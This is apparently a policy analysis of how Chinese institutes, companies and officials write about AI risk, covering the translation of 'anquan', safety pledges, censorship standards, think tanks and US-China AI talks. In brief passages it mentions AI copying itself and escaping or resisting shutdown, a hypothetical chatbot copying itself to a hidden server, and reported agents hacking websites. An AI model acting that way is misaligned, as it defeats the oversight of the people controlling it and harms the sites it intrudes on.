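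Authors and editors mostly removed material about China. Only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned rivalry between the United States and China, although it is central to all four essays. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated Amodei almost completely but left out the paragraph that singles out the party as a threat. AI Era, a popular technology account, cut every mention of China from its timeline of "AI 2027". The commentary attributes most of these cuts to individual writers and editors, since the originals are freely available in China and some articles do discuss the rivalry. It adds that readers may find technology more interesting than geopolitics. That could explain why an article mentions China only briefly, but it hardly explains why one paragraph was removed from an otherwise complete translation.

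### What students said when asked

Surveys can reveal opinions that people don't publish. The China Brief study surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities, between 18 and 20 April 2024. Eighty per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm. Only 17.3 per cent thought machines with AI could threaten the human race, and misaligned AI ranked last among possible causes of human extinction, as it had in a similar American survey. But when the students ranked the risks of AI itself, surveillance or loss of privacy came first, with 26.6 per cent of first choices.

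The students answered anonymously, but they gave their WeChat IDs in order to be paid, so a nervous student had reason to be careful. The researchers worried most about self-censorship on two political questions. 85.3 per cent of the students agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI, and 60.7 per cent disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Both majorities match Beijing's preferences. But 82 per cent of Americans, who had no reason to fear Beijing, also supported regulation of AI in a 2022 poll, so the students' support for regulation is not in itself evidence of self-censorship.

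Fear should, if anything, have led students to rank surveillance lower, which makes that answer more credible than the others. But the question didn't specify whose surveillance, so some students may have been thinking of app companies. Students at two elite universities in 2024 also aren't representative of the country or of the staff of its institutes.

### The argument from silence

Foreign readers sometimes reason that Chinese institutes rarely discuss state misuse of AI, so they do not fear it. Written out, the argument runs as follows:

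1. Chinese institutes rarely discuss misuse of AI by the state.
2. Institutes that feared such misuse would discuss it.
3. Therefore Chinese institutes do not fear it.

The first premise holds only in the narrower sense that discussion of misuse by the Chinese state is hard to find in published work. Outsiders don't see internal reports, so they can't tell whether those discuss it. Chinese authors do write about states and AI in general terms. One summary of Amodei's essay kept his warning about "misuse for seizing power" but left out the state he had named.

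The argument fails at its second premise. Lao feared the state's use of surveillance, said so, and repeatedly lost her posts or her account. A colleague who shared her fear but had less courage would publish nothing, and so would a colleague who didn't share it. The premise also assumes that everyone at an institute thinks alike, when some staff may be worried and others not.

Silence about a risk is informative only when a worried author would probably have spoken. Suppose a reader thinks it 50 per cent likely that an institute fears misuse of AI by the Chinese state. If institutes with this fear would keep it out of print 95 times in 100, and institutes without it would be silent 99 times in 100, silence lowers the reader's estimate only to 49 per cent. On loss of control, a worried institute might be silent 30 times in 100 and an unworried one 80 times, so silence would lower the estimate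 from 50 per cent to 27. The numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would have the same pattern.

The same calculation counts against the opposite inference, that Chinese experts must be terrified of their own state because they never mention it, since their silence shifted the reader's estimate one point away from that conclusion.

It also helps to ask what authors elsewhere leave out. Liu and colleagues, at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, test models in seven risk areas, none of which is a government's use of AI against its own citizens. American developers also mostly leave this out of their frontier risk tests, since it is hard to measure by testing a model. The laboratory could have left it out for the same reason, although politics may also have played a part.

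### Which risks are costly to name

How dangerous it is for an author to name a risk has little to do with how bad the outcome would be, and seems to depend mainly on whom the author blames. A Chinese website can publish warnings that AI may take over the world, while a law professor who objected to an internet ID lost her account. Fraud can be blamed on criminals and job losses on employers, so in both cases the state can present itself as the protector.

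Discussing loss of control puts the blame on a machine, and officials have raised the risk themselves. Chang and Hsiao report that in 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the party's internet regulator, updated its AI safety framework to warn that AI might gain "self-awareness", escape human control and seek outside resources to copy itself. Since Xi's 2026 speech, mentioning loss of control has been an easy way to agree with him. If an institute writes at length about AI risk and omits it, the omission is probably better evidence of its authors' judgement than a paragraph on the subject would be.

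Criticism of policy is riskier. As Wang describes them, the "AI island" articles complained about a lack of access to foreign tools and did not challenge the party's right to rule. Chinese censors often tolerate complaints about poor government performance, but this one was about a deliberate policy and cast doubt on China's progress in a technology where the leadership wants the country to lead. An argument that China should slow its AI development would probably carry similar risks. A company that publishes bad results about its own model faces a different risk, from its regulators and customers.

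People take the greatest risk when they name the Chinese state as the source of harm. Even jokes can attract the police. Wang recounts that onlookers at a 2023 Halloween parade in Shanghai saw officers questioning a man dressed as a surveillance camera.

Some researchers may get around this by writing about a capability without saying who would use it. Liu and colleagues measure how well AI models persuade and manipulate people, an ordinary subject for any safety laboratory. Wang points out that a propaganda department could use the same capability, but a Chinese laboratory can publish the measurements without mentioning that.

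## The word anquan and the problem of translation

Even when a Chinese author writes openly about danger, a foreign reader may misunderstand the central word, *anquan* (安全). It means both safety and security, so an English translator has to choose one or print both. The same word appears in the Chinese terms for food safety, cybersecurity (literally "network *anquan*") and national security.

In discussions of AI, *anquan* can refer to accidents, such as a robot arm hitting a worker, or to cyberattacks on a model or its data. It can also refer to chatbot output that the authorities forbid, or to anything that threatens party rule. Falling behind can count too. Chinese policy advisers often repeat a party phrase that Sheehan, the Carnegie Endowment analyst, translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", where "security" is *anquan*. English-speaking researchers mostly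 use "AI safety" for harm that an AI system causes or helps people to cause, and few of them would classify a paper on removing political content from training data as AI safety. So a Chinese report on "AI *anquan*" and an English report on "AI safety" can cover different subjects even when their titles match in translation.

Engineers often don't need two words. *具身智能安全* (roughly, "the *anquan* of embodied intelligence"; Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) summarises a China Computer Federation meeting about robots run by AI models. It warns that attackers could exploit a robot's hardware, software or data and so endanger people's bodies and privacy. In English, the break-in is a security failure and the injury is a safety failure. Chinese uses *anquan* for both, and it is reasonable to see them as one problem.

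Chinese authors can make *anquan* more precise by putting another word in front of it. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI *anquan* governance, distinguishes "AI *anquan*" from the older fields of network *anquan* and data *anquan*. It argues that AI risks take more varied forms, that defences are immature and that testing is harder. This distinction shows that "AI *anquan*" is wider than cybersecurity, but not how much wider.

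### One clause in the Third Plenum decision

The party's own English version of its July 2024 Third Plenum decision includes the clause "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates it more directly as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Both versions use "safety", but neither specifies which dangers the leaders had in mind.

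Sheehan inferred the meaning from the text around the clause. The clause appears in a long section on national security, under a heading on the governance of public security, in a subsection that also covers disaster prevention and relief, food and drug safety, and early warning of biological threats. The sentence just before it calls for a stronger cybersecurity system. He concluded that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public, comparable to natural disasters, industrial accidents or epidemics. He was confident that they did not mean chatbot content, because the decision covers that briefly in a separate section.

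This inference gives stronger evidence of what the term excludes than of what it means. The drafters had already put online content elsewhere, so they had little reason to mean it here. But the neighbouring items suggest different meanings. Food and drug safety involves inspecting ordinary products, early warning of epidemics concerns rare catastrophes, and cybersecurity, the nearest item, concerns attackers. An AI regulator modelled on drug inspection would do very different work from one modelled on epidemic control.

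Official commentary in the following weeks weakened the positive half of Sheehan's reading. An explainer issued with the decision mentioned AI's risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but did not explicitly mention frontier risks. A later op-ed in the People's Daily, the newspaper of the party's Central Committee, called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models", which is much closer to what Western researchers mean by AI safety. Sheehan called the result a mixed picture and left open which risks the party meant. The explainer probably counts for more than the op-ed because it was issued with the decision, so the commentary hurt his reading slightly more than it helped, though it did not affect his point about chatbot content.

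### The company pledge in Chinese and English

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed a set of voluntary AI safety commitments. CAICT announced the pledge, and the industry alliance it manages organised it. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found that it strongly resembles the commitments that mostly Western developers made in Seoul in May 2024. Both include commitments to transparency and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Some of the wording is identical, and Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. He also points out that the Chinese companies did not promise, as the Seoul signatories had, to set red lines for dangerous capabilities and to plan what they would do if a model crossed one. The Chinese pledge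 has more on protecting data and infrastructure.

The Chinese title of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) uses the single word *anquan*. In the English version, the translators used "safety" in some places, "security" in others and "safety and security" in others. For example, a company promises to set up "safety teams" and to appoint a leader responsible for "AI safety and security".

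An expanded version came out in July 2025 through CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) prints the Chinese and English side by side, and most of the English sentences closely follow the December version. The first commitment uses *anquan* six times in Chinese. In the matching phrases, the December translation has "safety" four times and "safety and security" twice, while the July translation has both words all six times, usually with "security" first. The English title also changed from "Safety" to "Security and Safety". Both Chinese titles just use *anquan*, so the change in the English title doesn't show that the companies had become more interested in security in those seven months.

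Most of the individual commitments are clearer than the title. The one on data covers encryption, access controls and data poisoning (an attacker's tampering with training data), so *anquan* there means security. The one on infrastructure calls for penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in. The commitment on model testing shares the term "red-teaming" with Seoul, but it gives priority to general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Those tests would mostly check whether a product works reliably, so they would not show whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

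The sixth commitment comes closest to addressing frontier AI risk. In the December English version, companies promise to assess "security risks" in AI agents and robots, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements". Few English speakers would call bias a security risk, so "safety" would have been the better word. The July version omits "uncontrollable elements", the one phrase that hinted at loss of control, in both languages. Companies instead promise to guard against the misuse of AI in high-risk settings. CAICT presented the July text as adding protection against frontier risks, which is fair if the risk is misuse but not if it is loss of control.

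Some differences between the Chinese and English versions do not depend on how *anquan* is translated. In the Chinese version of the July pledge, the companies call their self-discipline essential to winning the trust of "society" (社会). In the English version, they want to win the trust of "the international community". The Carnegie Endowment gives CnAISDA's Chinese name with development before *anquan*, but its English name as "China AI Safety and Development Association". Every organisation adjusts its message to its audience, so none of this is sinister, but a foreigner who reads only the English will get a slightly more outward-looking and safety-minded pledge than Chinese readers got.

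### What the 2025 standards count as a risk

The strongest evidence that *anquan* can mean censorship is a group of national standards for generative AI services. Alex Colville of the China Media Project attributes them to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and dates them to March 2025, but the cover of the main standard lists China's market regulator and its standards administration and gives an issue date of 25 April 2025. The main standard took effect that November.

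The Chinese title of SAMR's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025) is hard to translate because it contains *anquan* twice. The regulator's own English title uses "cybersecurity" for the first and "security" for the second. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, translated them as "cybersecurity" and "safety" in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). Both translations are defensible, but someone searching for Chinese rules on AI safety would be more likely to find CSET's.

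An appendix lists 31 main *anquan* risks. The first group is violations of "core socialist values", the party's official list of public virtues. Colville's examples include "undermining national unity and social stability" and "endangering national security". Companies have to test a model's *anquan* with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which they must update at least once a month. The questions must cover every type of content and every language that the service supports.

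A set of sample questions shows what might count as a wrong answer. The questions are not part of the standard, but they were marketed as a supplement to it, and a body with a key role in drafting the standard helped write them. They treat advocating human rights as something that can threaten state power, and efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as something that can undermine national unity. Colville asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and praised the government's work. Alibaba's model suggested some, along with government-sponsored ones. One question put to three models is too little for a test, but the answers are what one would expect from the sample questions.

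Much of the rest would look familiar to a European regulator. CSET's comments on an earlier draft, in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, describe a focus on content the party finds objectionable, from pornography, bullying and hate speech to copyright infringement and criticism of the party's monopoly on power. The draft of a companion standard on training data, translated in CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, likewise puts people's physical safety, the prevention of disinformation and the censorship of criticism under one definition. It is uncertain how strictly officials enforce these requirements, and CSET doubts that they can enforce the more demanding parts while Chinese companies release new models so quickly.

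Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December pledge also worked on the standards. Colville infers that "AI safety and security" in the pledge probably has the same meaning, with political security first, and concludes that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI have not converged. The overlap shows that these companies knew the censorship sense of the word, but not that they meant it throughout the pledge, whose passages on penetration tests and data poisoning have nothing to do with socialist values. Two scientists who worked on the standards had also written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan, so the same people evidently use the word in both senses, depending on the task. Institutions do too, since TC260, the standards committee whose website carried the main standard, also issued the AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers loss of control.

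### Which humans are in control

"Human control" is also ambiguous, though it looks easier to interpret than *anquan*. When Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative calls for AI to stay under human control, it could mean control by an engineer who can shut a system down, the company that sells it, the person using it or the state that licenses it. Sheehan read the leaders' older calls for "controllable" AI as being about the state.

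Two imaginary chatbots show how control by engineers differs from control by the state. One does whatever its engineers tell it and never resists being switched off, but it discusses democracy in Taiwan with anyone who asks. The other always gives the approved answer on Taiwan, but it copies itself to a server that its owners don't know about. The second would alarm a researcher worried about loss of control, while a censor would reject the first. A party official would reject both, because an AI that escapes its engineers, as the second does, has also escaped the state. This is why the phrase suits the party so well.

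The interests of engineers and the state can still diverge. If a company trained its model to refuse police requests for help with surveillance, its engineers would control the model in that respect and the state would not. Chinese texts that promise "human control" almost never specify whose control should take precedence in such a case, and Western texts seldom do.

Sometimes the context makes the meaning clear. Joe Biden and Xi agreed that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, where "human" clearly means military and political commanders as opposed to a machine. The People's Daily op-ed is nearly as clear because it applies "controllability" to large models themselves, which suggests an engineering meaning.

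### "Super intelligence" and AI

Ambiguous terms can also come from Washington. After Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026, the Trump administration said in a fact sheet that the two governments had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", or "SI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes this as Trump's new preferred name for the technology. Three days after the fact sheet, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was ready to keep up exchanges through the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). He seems to have meant the talks that Berkowitz's headline calls a "super intelligence" dialogue.

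AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field, but the White House uses it for AI in general. A literal Chinese translation will therefore suggest that the two governments agreed to discuss machines that may not exist yet. Translating it as "AI" will describe the subject better but drop a term that Beijing accepted, according to the American account.

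Guo may have been deliberately avoiding Trump's word, or he may just have used the ordinary Chinese one, as spokespeople do, so his choice isn't evidence that Beijing takes superintelligence less seriously than Washington does. The American wording is equally poor evidence that both governments are worried about it. That wording also makes the term a less useful clue in Chinese writing, since an institute that writes about "super intelligence" from now on may only be quoting the name of the talks.

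### How often the official English differs

Mokry (2022), in *What is Lost in Translation?*, compared selected passages from 91 Chinese foreign policy speeches and documents, issued between 2013 and 2019, with their official English translations. The passages covered the government's view of the world, its goals and its means. She sorted the differences into three kinds. A minor difference leaves the meaning unchanged, such as translating "international situation" as "world". A difference in degree keeps the meaning but changes its strength. In the 2017 party congress report, for example, "push forward the establishment" of a community of shared future became "build" in English. A substantive difference changes the meaning.

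China Focus' *What's Lost in Translation?* found some difference between the Chinese and English versions of more than half of the documents, and at least one difference in degree or substance in almost half. Of the substantive differences, 91 per cent altered the intentions that China signalled, as did 68 per cent of the differences in degree. In 70 per cent of the substantive cases, the Chinese version signalled more ambition at odds with existing international norms. In the Chinese report to the 2017 party congress, for instance, the government is speeding up the transformation of global governance, while in the English it is encouraging the evolution of global governance. Reports to party congresses, the most authoritative documents in the system, averaged three differences in degree each, while Xi's domestic speeches had none.

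These figures come from foreign policy statements, and nobody seems to have made the same comparison for texts on AI. Deciding which ambitions conflict with existing norms is also partly a matter of judgement. But when Mokry ran the Chinese texts through Google Translate and DeepL, the results revealed every difference in degree and about 95 to 97 per cent of the substantive ones. A reader with no Chinese can therefore check an official translation for missing or softened passages in a few minutes.

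Checking an English translation against a machine translation can reveal a missing sentence or a softened verb, but it won't help much with *anquan*. The word can be translated faithfully as either "safety" or "security", so a machine translation involves the same choice as a human one.

Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, has called Beijing's English translations "never right", according to the South China Morning Post's *'Never right'* (2025), and wants his staff to read the Chinese. MultiLingual's *Beijing English Translations Spark Diplomatic Debate* gives an example from a phone call in which Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, used the idiom *hao zi wei zhi* to Rubio. The idiom often has the tone of a warning to behave oneself, but Beijing's official English was "act accordingly".

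Rubio's rule is a good habit, but the reasoning behind it is flawed because the Chinese version isn't necessarily the sincere one. Bell (2022), in *Translators and traitors*, points out that the foreign ministry's Chinese statements are aimed more at readers at home. The English may sometimes be closer to what diplomats told the other side, with less display for a domestic audience. Foreign translators can also mislead. CSIS's *Translation Matters* argues that the conclusions of a November 2020 US State Department paper on the "China challenge" depended heavily on one translation of a Chinese phrase.

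### A rule for reading anquan

Readers will find it most useful to identify what must not happen, according to the passage, and who or what would cause it, instead of translating *anquan*.

| What must not happen | What would cause it | Sense of *anquan* |
|---|---|---|
| An injury, a crash, a wrong diagnosis | A faulty product | Safety, in the everyday sense |
| A data leak, a break-in, poisoned training data | An attacker | Cybersecurity or data security |
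| A forbidden answer or image | The model's output | Content control |
| Separatism, subversion, loss of party authority | Political opponents or foreign powers | Political or national security |
| A model that copies itself or resists shutdown | The AI system | Safety, in the sense of frontier AI risk |

If the passage names no event, the proposed remedy often shows which sense of *anquan* is meant. Encryption implies an attacker, a bank of political test questions implies content control, and a shutdown procedure implies a machine that might not obey. The next best clues are the words joined to *anquan* and the neighbouring items in the document, which Sheehan used to interpret the Third Plenum clause. The author's employer is a weaker clue, since TC260 and CAICT both use several senses, and the official English translation is weaker still.

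The rule works on most of the company pledge but fails on one promise in the first commitment, which may be the most important in the text. The companies undertake to set *anquan* risk "baselines" that fit their actual needs. The passage mentions no bad event, attacker or remedy, and the promises next to it are to appoint a responsible manager and to take precautions when releasing open-source models. A reader familiar with the Seoul commitments will probably take the baselines as a cautious version of the red lines, a level of danger that a company shouldn't accept, while a reader familiar with the 2025 standards will probably take them as a minimum score on the 31 risks, which companies would have to meet anyway to get a chatbot approved. The translations don't settle the question, because the December one uses "safety" and the July one "security and safety". The companies may have meant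 both, or may have been able to agree on the wording because each could decide for itself what it meant. A translator should keep both English words there, and an analyst shouldn't count the phrase as evidence for either reading.

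## Writing for foreign governments and audiences

The companies behind the July 2025 pledge worded it a little differently for foreign readers. Many other Chinese texts on AI risk are also written with foreigners in mind, and their writers can have good reasons to publish that have little to do with how dangerous they think AI is.

A government signals when it says or does something to change what another government believes about its intentions or abilities. Propaganda aims to persuade a public, and negotiation aims to reach terms. One statement can serve all three purposes. When Xi tells Donald Trump that AI must stay under human control, he may be signalling that China would join an arrangement to keep it there. When state media print the remark in English, it works as propaganda for readers in Jakarta or Nairobi, who have no say in any such arrangement but may come away thinking that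 China is the more responsible power. The remark would become part of a negotiation if Chinese diplomats offered to keep humans in charge of certain weapons and asked Washington to accept the same limit.

Think tanks can't offer terms on the government's behalf, so their papers mostly signal or persuade. Some institutes also prepare for negotiations by trying out an idea on foreigners before any official has to defend it.

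### Discourse power and the fear of exclusion

The 2015 Opinions told think tanks to increase China's discourse power. The concept assumes that the choice of words and topics in a debate affects who wins it. If most governments defined trustworthy AI as AI built on democratic values, Chinese systems would fail the definition before anyone had tested them. If they decided instead that AI governance was chiefly about giving poorer countries access to the technology, American limits on chip exports would look like the main obstacle. Neither view depends on how likely AI is to escape human control.

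China has some reason to fear that other countries will write the rules for AI without it. The United States has restricted Chinese access to advanced chips since October 2022. Foreign AI safety institutes formed an international network in November 2024 with ten members, not including China. The members could agree on tests that foreign customers later require Chinese products to pass. China prefers to discuss AI at the United Nations, where developing countries hold most of the votes.

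The exclusion has never been complete. Britain invited China to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and China signed the summit's declaration. Singer, Elmgren and Guest argue in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) that the presence of prominent Chinese figures at such events helped make AI safety a legitimate subject in China, though it still ranked below economic growth. If they are right, diplomacy produced some of China's domestic concern about AI, a possibility that readers tend to overlook when they treat concern expressed abroad as a show.

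### Messages that contest, promote or deter

Grünberg and Stec sort Chinese think tanks' messages to foreigners into three types. Contesting messages attack the power of the United States or the West in the international system. Promoting messages present Chinese initiatives as good for partner countries. Deterring messages warn others away from Beijing's red lines, such as Taiwan, sometimes with thinly veiled threats of economic punishment. The scheme comes from writing on geopolitics and only partly fits AI.

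Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, a day after Washington tightened its chip rules and two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The Initiative contests American policy without naming the United States, by opposing exclusive groups, technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. It also promotes China as the champion of developing countries and calls for giving them a larger voice. But it lists precautions too, including risk assessment, testing and human control, that don't belong to any of the three types. Xue Lan's committee had already called for human control within China two years earlier, so that call wasn't devised for the summit.

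The Action Plan that China published at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 is mostly promotion. It came three days after the Trump administration's own AI Action Plan, which presented AI as a race for the United States to win. The Chinese plan offers shared infrastructure, open-source cooperation and training for poorer countries, and devotes one of its 13 points to safety governance. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. Hosting the organization would add to China's discourse power for a long time, because a host can influence its agenda and staffing. The organization could also do useful safety work.

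Messages meant to deter usually concern chips and Taiwan rather than the dangers of AI. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Three days later Xi told Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan or risk major disruption to relations, and in the same meeting asked for cooperation on AI safety.

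The types classify messages by purpose, not by what the author believes. If the head of an American AI lab called for everyone to slow down, a Chinese commentator could contest the proposal as a plan to preserve America's lead, or promote China's own initiatives as a better way to manage the danger. The commentator could write either article whether they privately feared the danger or dismissed it.

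Grünberg and Stec also observe that Chinese think-tank staff adjust their message to their audience. With Europeans, they mention Xi Jinping Thought less than they do with developing countries and stress the prospects for coordination, usually in general terms, without concrete action points. A Chinese AI paper that proposes a particular test, threshold or reporting procedure is therefore more specific than promotion requires.

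### CnAISDA, a body built to meet foreigners

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) first appeared in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris, where its leaders described it as China's version of an AI safety institute. Its Chinese name uses the term "research network", which is more accurate than "association".

CnAISDA links existing institutions instead of replacing them. Singer and colleagues list Tsinghua University, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT among the participants, and were most surprised to find the China Center for Information Industry Development, a body under the industry ministry that does little work on AI. The center may be there to provide administrative support, as it does for more than twenty other organisations. It may also represent industrial development, as a counterweight to the members who care most about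 safety. The network's listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, and its best-known experts include Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister.

CnAISDA mainly represents China in talks with foreigners and advises the government. It imposes no binding safety requirements on Chinese developers. Several of its members test models, but in mid-2025 Singer and colleagues found few signs that CnAISDA itself would test them, as the British and American institutes do. Its loose structure lets China's leadership avoid choosing one institution to run frontier AI policy. CnAISDA's leaders say they have the government's support. Singer and colleagues find this credible, though they could not establish CnAISDA's exact relationship with the government.

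Their paper draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents, and separates the experts' motives from the state's. It concludes that the experts appear genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, though the state probably cares more about a place in global discussions. It also suggests, based on a speech by Xi, that the group may be influencing the leadership. This would be important if true, but one speech that fits the group's ideas is weak evidence of that influence.

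Readers should therefore treat a text in CnAISDA's name differently from a text by one of its members. The network's statements represent China abroad and must be acceptable to a ministry's research bodies, a university and laboratories that build models, which favours wording that nobody objects to. The need for agreement may be why the July 2025 pledge dropped the phrase "uncontrollable elements". A paper by Yao or by the Shanghai laboratory's testers is a better guide to what Chinese specialists think about loss of control.

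### The Center for China and Globalization

CnAISDA is open about representing China, whereas the Center for China and Globalization (CCG) claims to be independent. Foreigners meet CCG far more often than its small role in policymaking would suggest. Wang Huiyao and his colleagues founded it in Beijing in 2008. It puts more effort into outreach than research, and stayed visible in Brussels throughout the pandemic, when other Chinese delegations stopped coming.

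Grünberg and Stec think CCG is useful to Beijing because it looks unofficial. It can explain a policy to foreigners informally, find out what they would accept, and test their reaction to a new idea without Beijing officially proposing it.

Grünberg and Stec doubt CCG's independence because of its founder's connections. Wang, a former counsellor to the State Council, sat until 2021 on the council of the Western Returned Scholars Association, an organisation for Chinese people who have studied abroad. The association says it is guided by the United Front Work Department, the party body that cultivates influential people outside the party. Grünberg and Stec concede that this does not directly confirm a link between the department and CCG, but conclude that CCG is probably closer to the party-state than it likes to admit.

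CCG disagrees. It states on its website that it is not an organ of the party or the government and that its money comes from Chinese private companies and multinationals. After the MERICS study appeared, CCG issued a statement stressing that it is a non-governmental, non-party organization that aims to improve communication between China and the world. MERICS noted the reply on its own page.

Both accounts could be accurate. CCG may have no official owner, while its founder has spent years in party-guided circles. The 2017 rules matter more than either account because they put every civil institute under party supervision, so "independent" can describe who funds a Chinese institute but not its relationship to the party.

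People at CCG sometimes repeat the ministries' positions. After the November 2026 chip rule, He Weiwen, a senior fellow there, told Global Times that the United States should take concrete steps to address the "negative factors" it had introduced. But many economists independent of Beijing also dislike export controls, so repeating the official line on chips reveals little about how free CCG is. A CCG paper that criticised a Chinese restriction just as plainly would be better evidence, and Wang's complaint about the credibility of government think tanks is partial evidence of this kind.

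### Outlets that hide their owners

Foreign readers can at least look up CCG and argue about it, but some Chinese state media conceal who they are, a practice the China Media Project calls "cloaking". Ho Kilpatrick, in *Lingua Sinica Newsletter, 13 June*, describes how the project investigated DeepChina in 2024 after a reader received unsolicited emails from it. The emails contained cheerful reports on China, including a short documentary about cotton fields in Xinjiang. DeepChina called itself "an elite academic initiative" that offered objective analysis. It had a Substack newsletter and more than 700,000 Facebook followers.

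Much of the same material appeared on a subdomain of China.org.cn, the Chinese government's portal. The state-run group that oversees the portal's production also publishes Beijing Review. That magazine is openly Chinese state media, so its readers can discount its articles as they see fit, which DeepChina's readers had no chance to do.

DeepChina was not about AI, and there seems to be no documented case of a cloaked outlet publishing analysis of frontier AI risk. One would not be hard to set up, but the well-known institutes already reach the foreign officials and scientists who care about the subject, and technical readers want to know who ran a test before they believe the result. A cloaked outlet would probably do better with a broad public argument, such as that American AI companies are reckless. If an unfamiliar English-language site publishes a striking Chinese assessment of AI risk,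 readers can check it in a few minutes with the China Media Project's method, which is to search for the same text on government domains and see who runs them.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Talks between the two governments also give Chinese institutes reasons to write about AI risk, and the reasons change with each round.

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Biden and Xi had agreed the previous November. They produced no joint statement. According to the White House, American officials raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's account supported a leading role for the United Nations and complained about American restrictions on Chinese AI. For Chinese authors, the meeting made frontier AI risk a normal topic in diplomacy as well as in computer science. The ministry's complaint also gave them a standard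 closing argument, that Washington cannot ask for cooperation on safety while it blocks chip exports. Biden and Xi's November 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons gave them a politically safe example to cite.

The talks resumed under Trump in September 2026, during the eighth round of US-China trade consultations. The headline of Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) overlooks the earlier talks in Geneva; China's commerce ministry had claimed only that this was the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). With trade officials in charge, institutes that work on trade and industry now have a reason to write about AI risk, and they may be quicker than computer scientists to connect it with tariffs and chips.

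Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the two countries would set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the leaders had agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue mechanisms and to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Wang's word "misuse" puts the focus on people, while "incidents" in the Xinhua report can also cover a system that acts on its own.

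The incident channel raised practical questions for Chinese analysts. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, who asked whether the agreement defines an incident and who sits at each end of the line. An incident could be a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. An institute that proposes a definition could help Chinese negotiators, and it has to say which dangers deserve a call to Washington, so its paper is more informative than one that only welcomes the channel. Chinese authors could also cite OpenAI, which had admitted that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. A Chinese author can discuss a foreign company's failure at no risk at home, so a long account of the OpenAI case isn't evidence that the author worries equally about Chinese systems.

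On 10 November Bessent said that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The remark gave Chinese laboratories a reason to publish their tests in English, to show that they had something to exchange. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had already been doing so for more than a year, so these talks can't have prompted its work. A laboratory that published its first frontier risk evaluation just before a round of talks would invite more suspicion.

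Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the second day of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The two governments have since given different impressions of what they agreed. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said that both countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua gave no reply from Trump on AI and mentioned neither the incident channel nor military AI. The only agreement it reported was to map out an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability".

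The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. He added that AI should not authorise major operations by itself, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports. No written statement after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" is the White House's name for AI). The Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account contained no limits on military systems, and that the American side had not explained whether a human would have to approve a whole operation or each strike.

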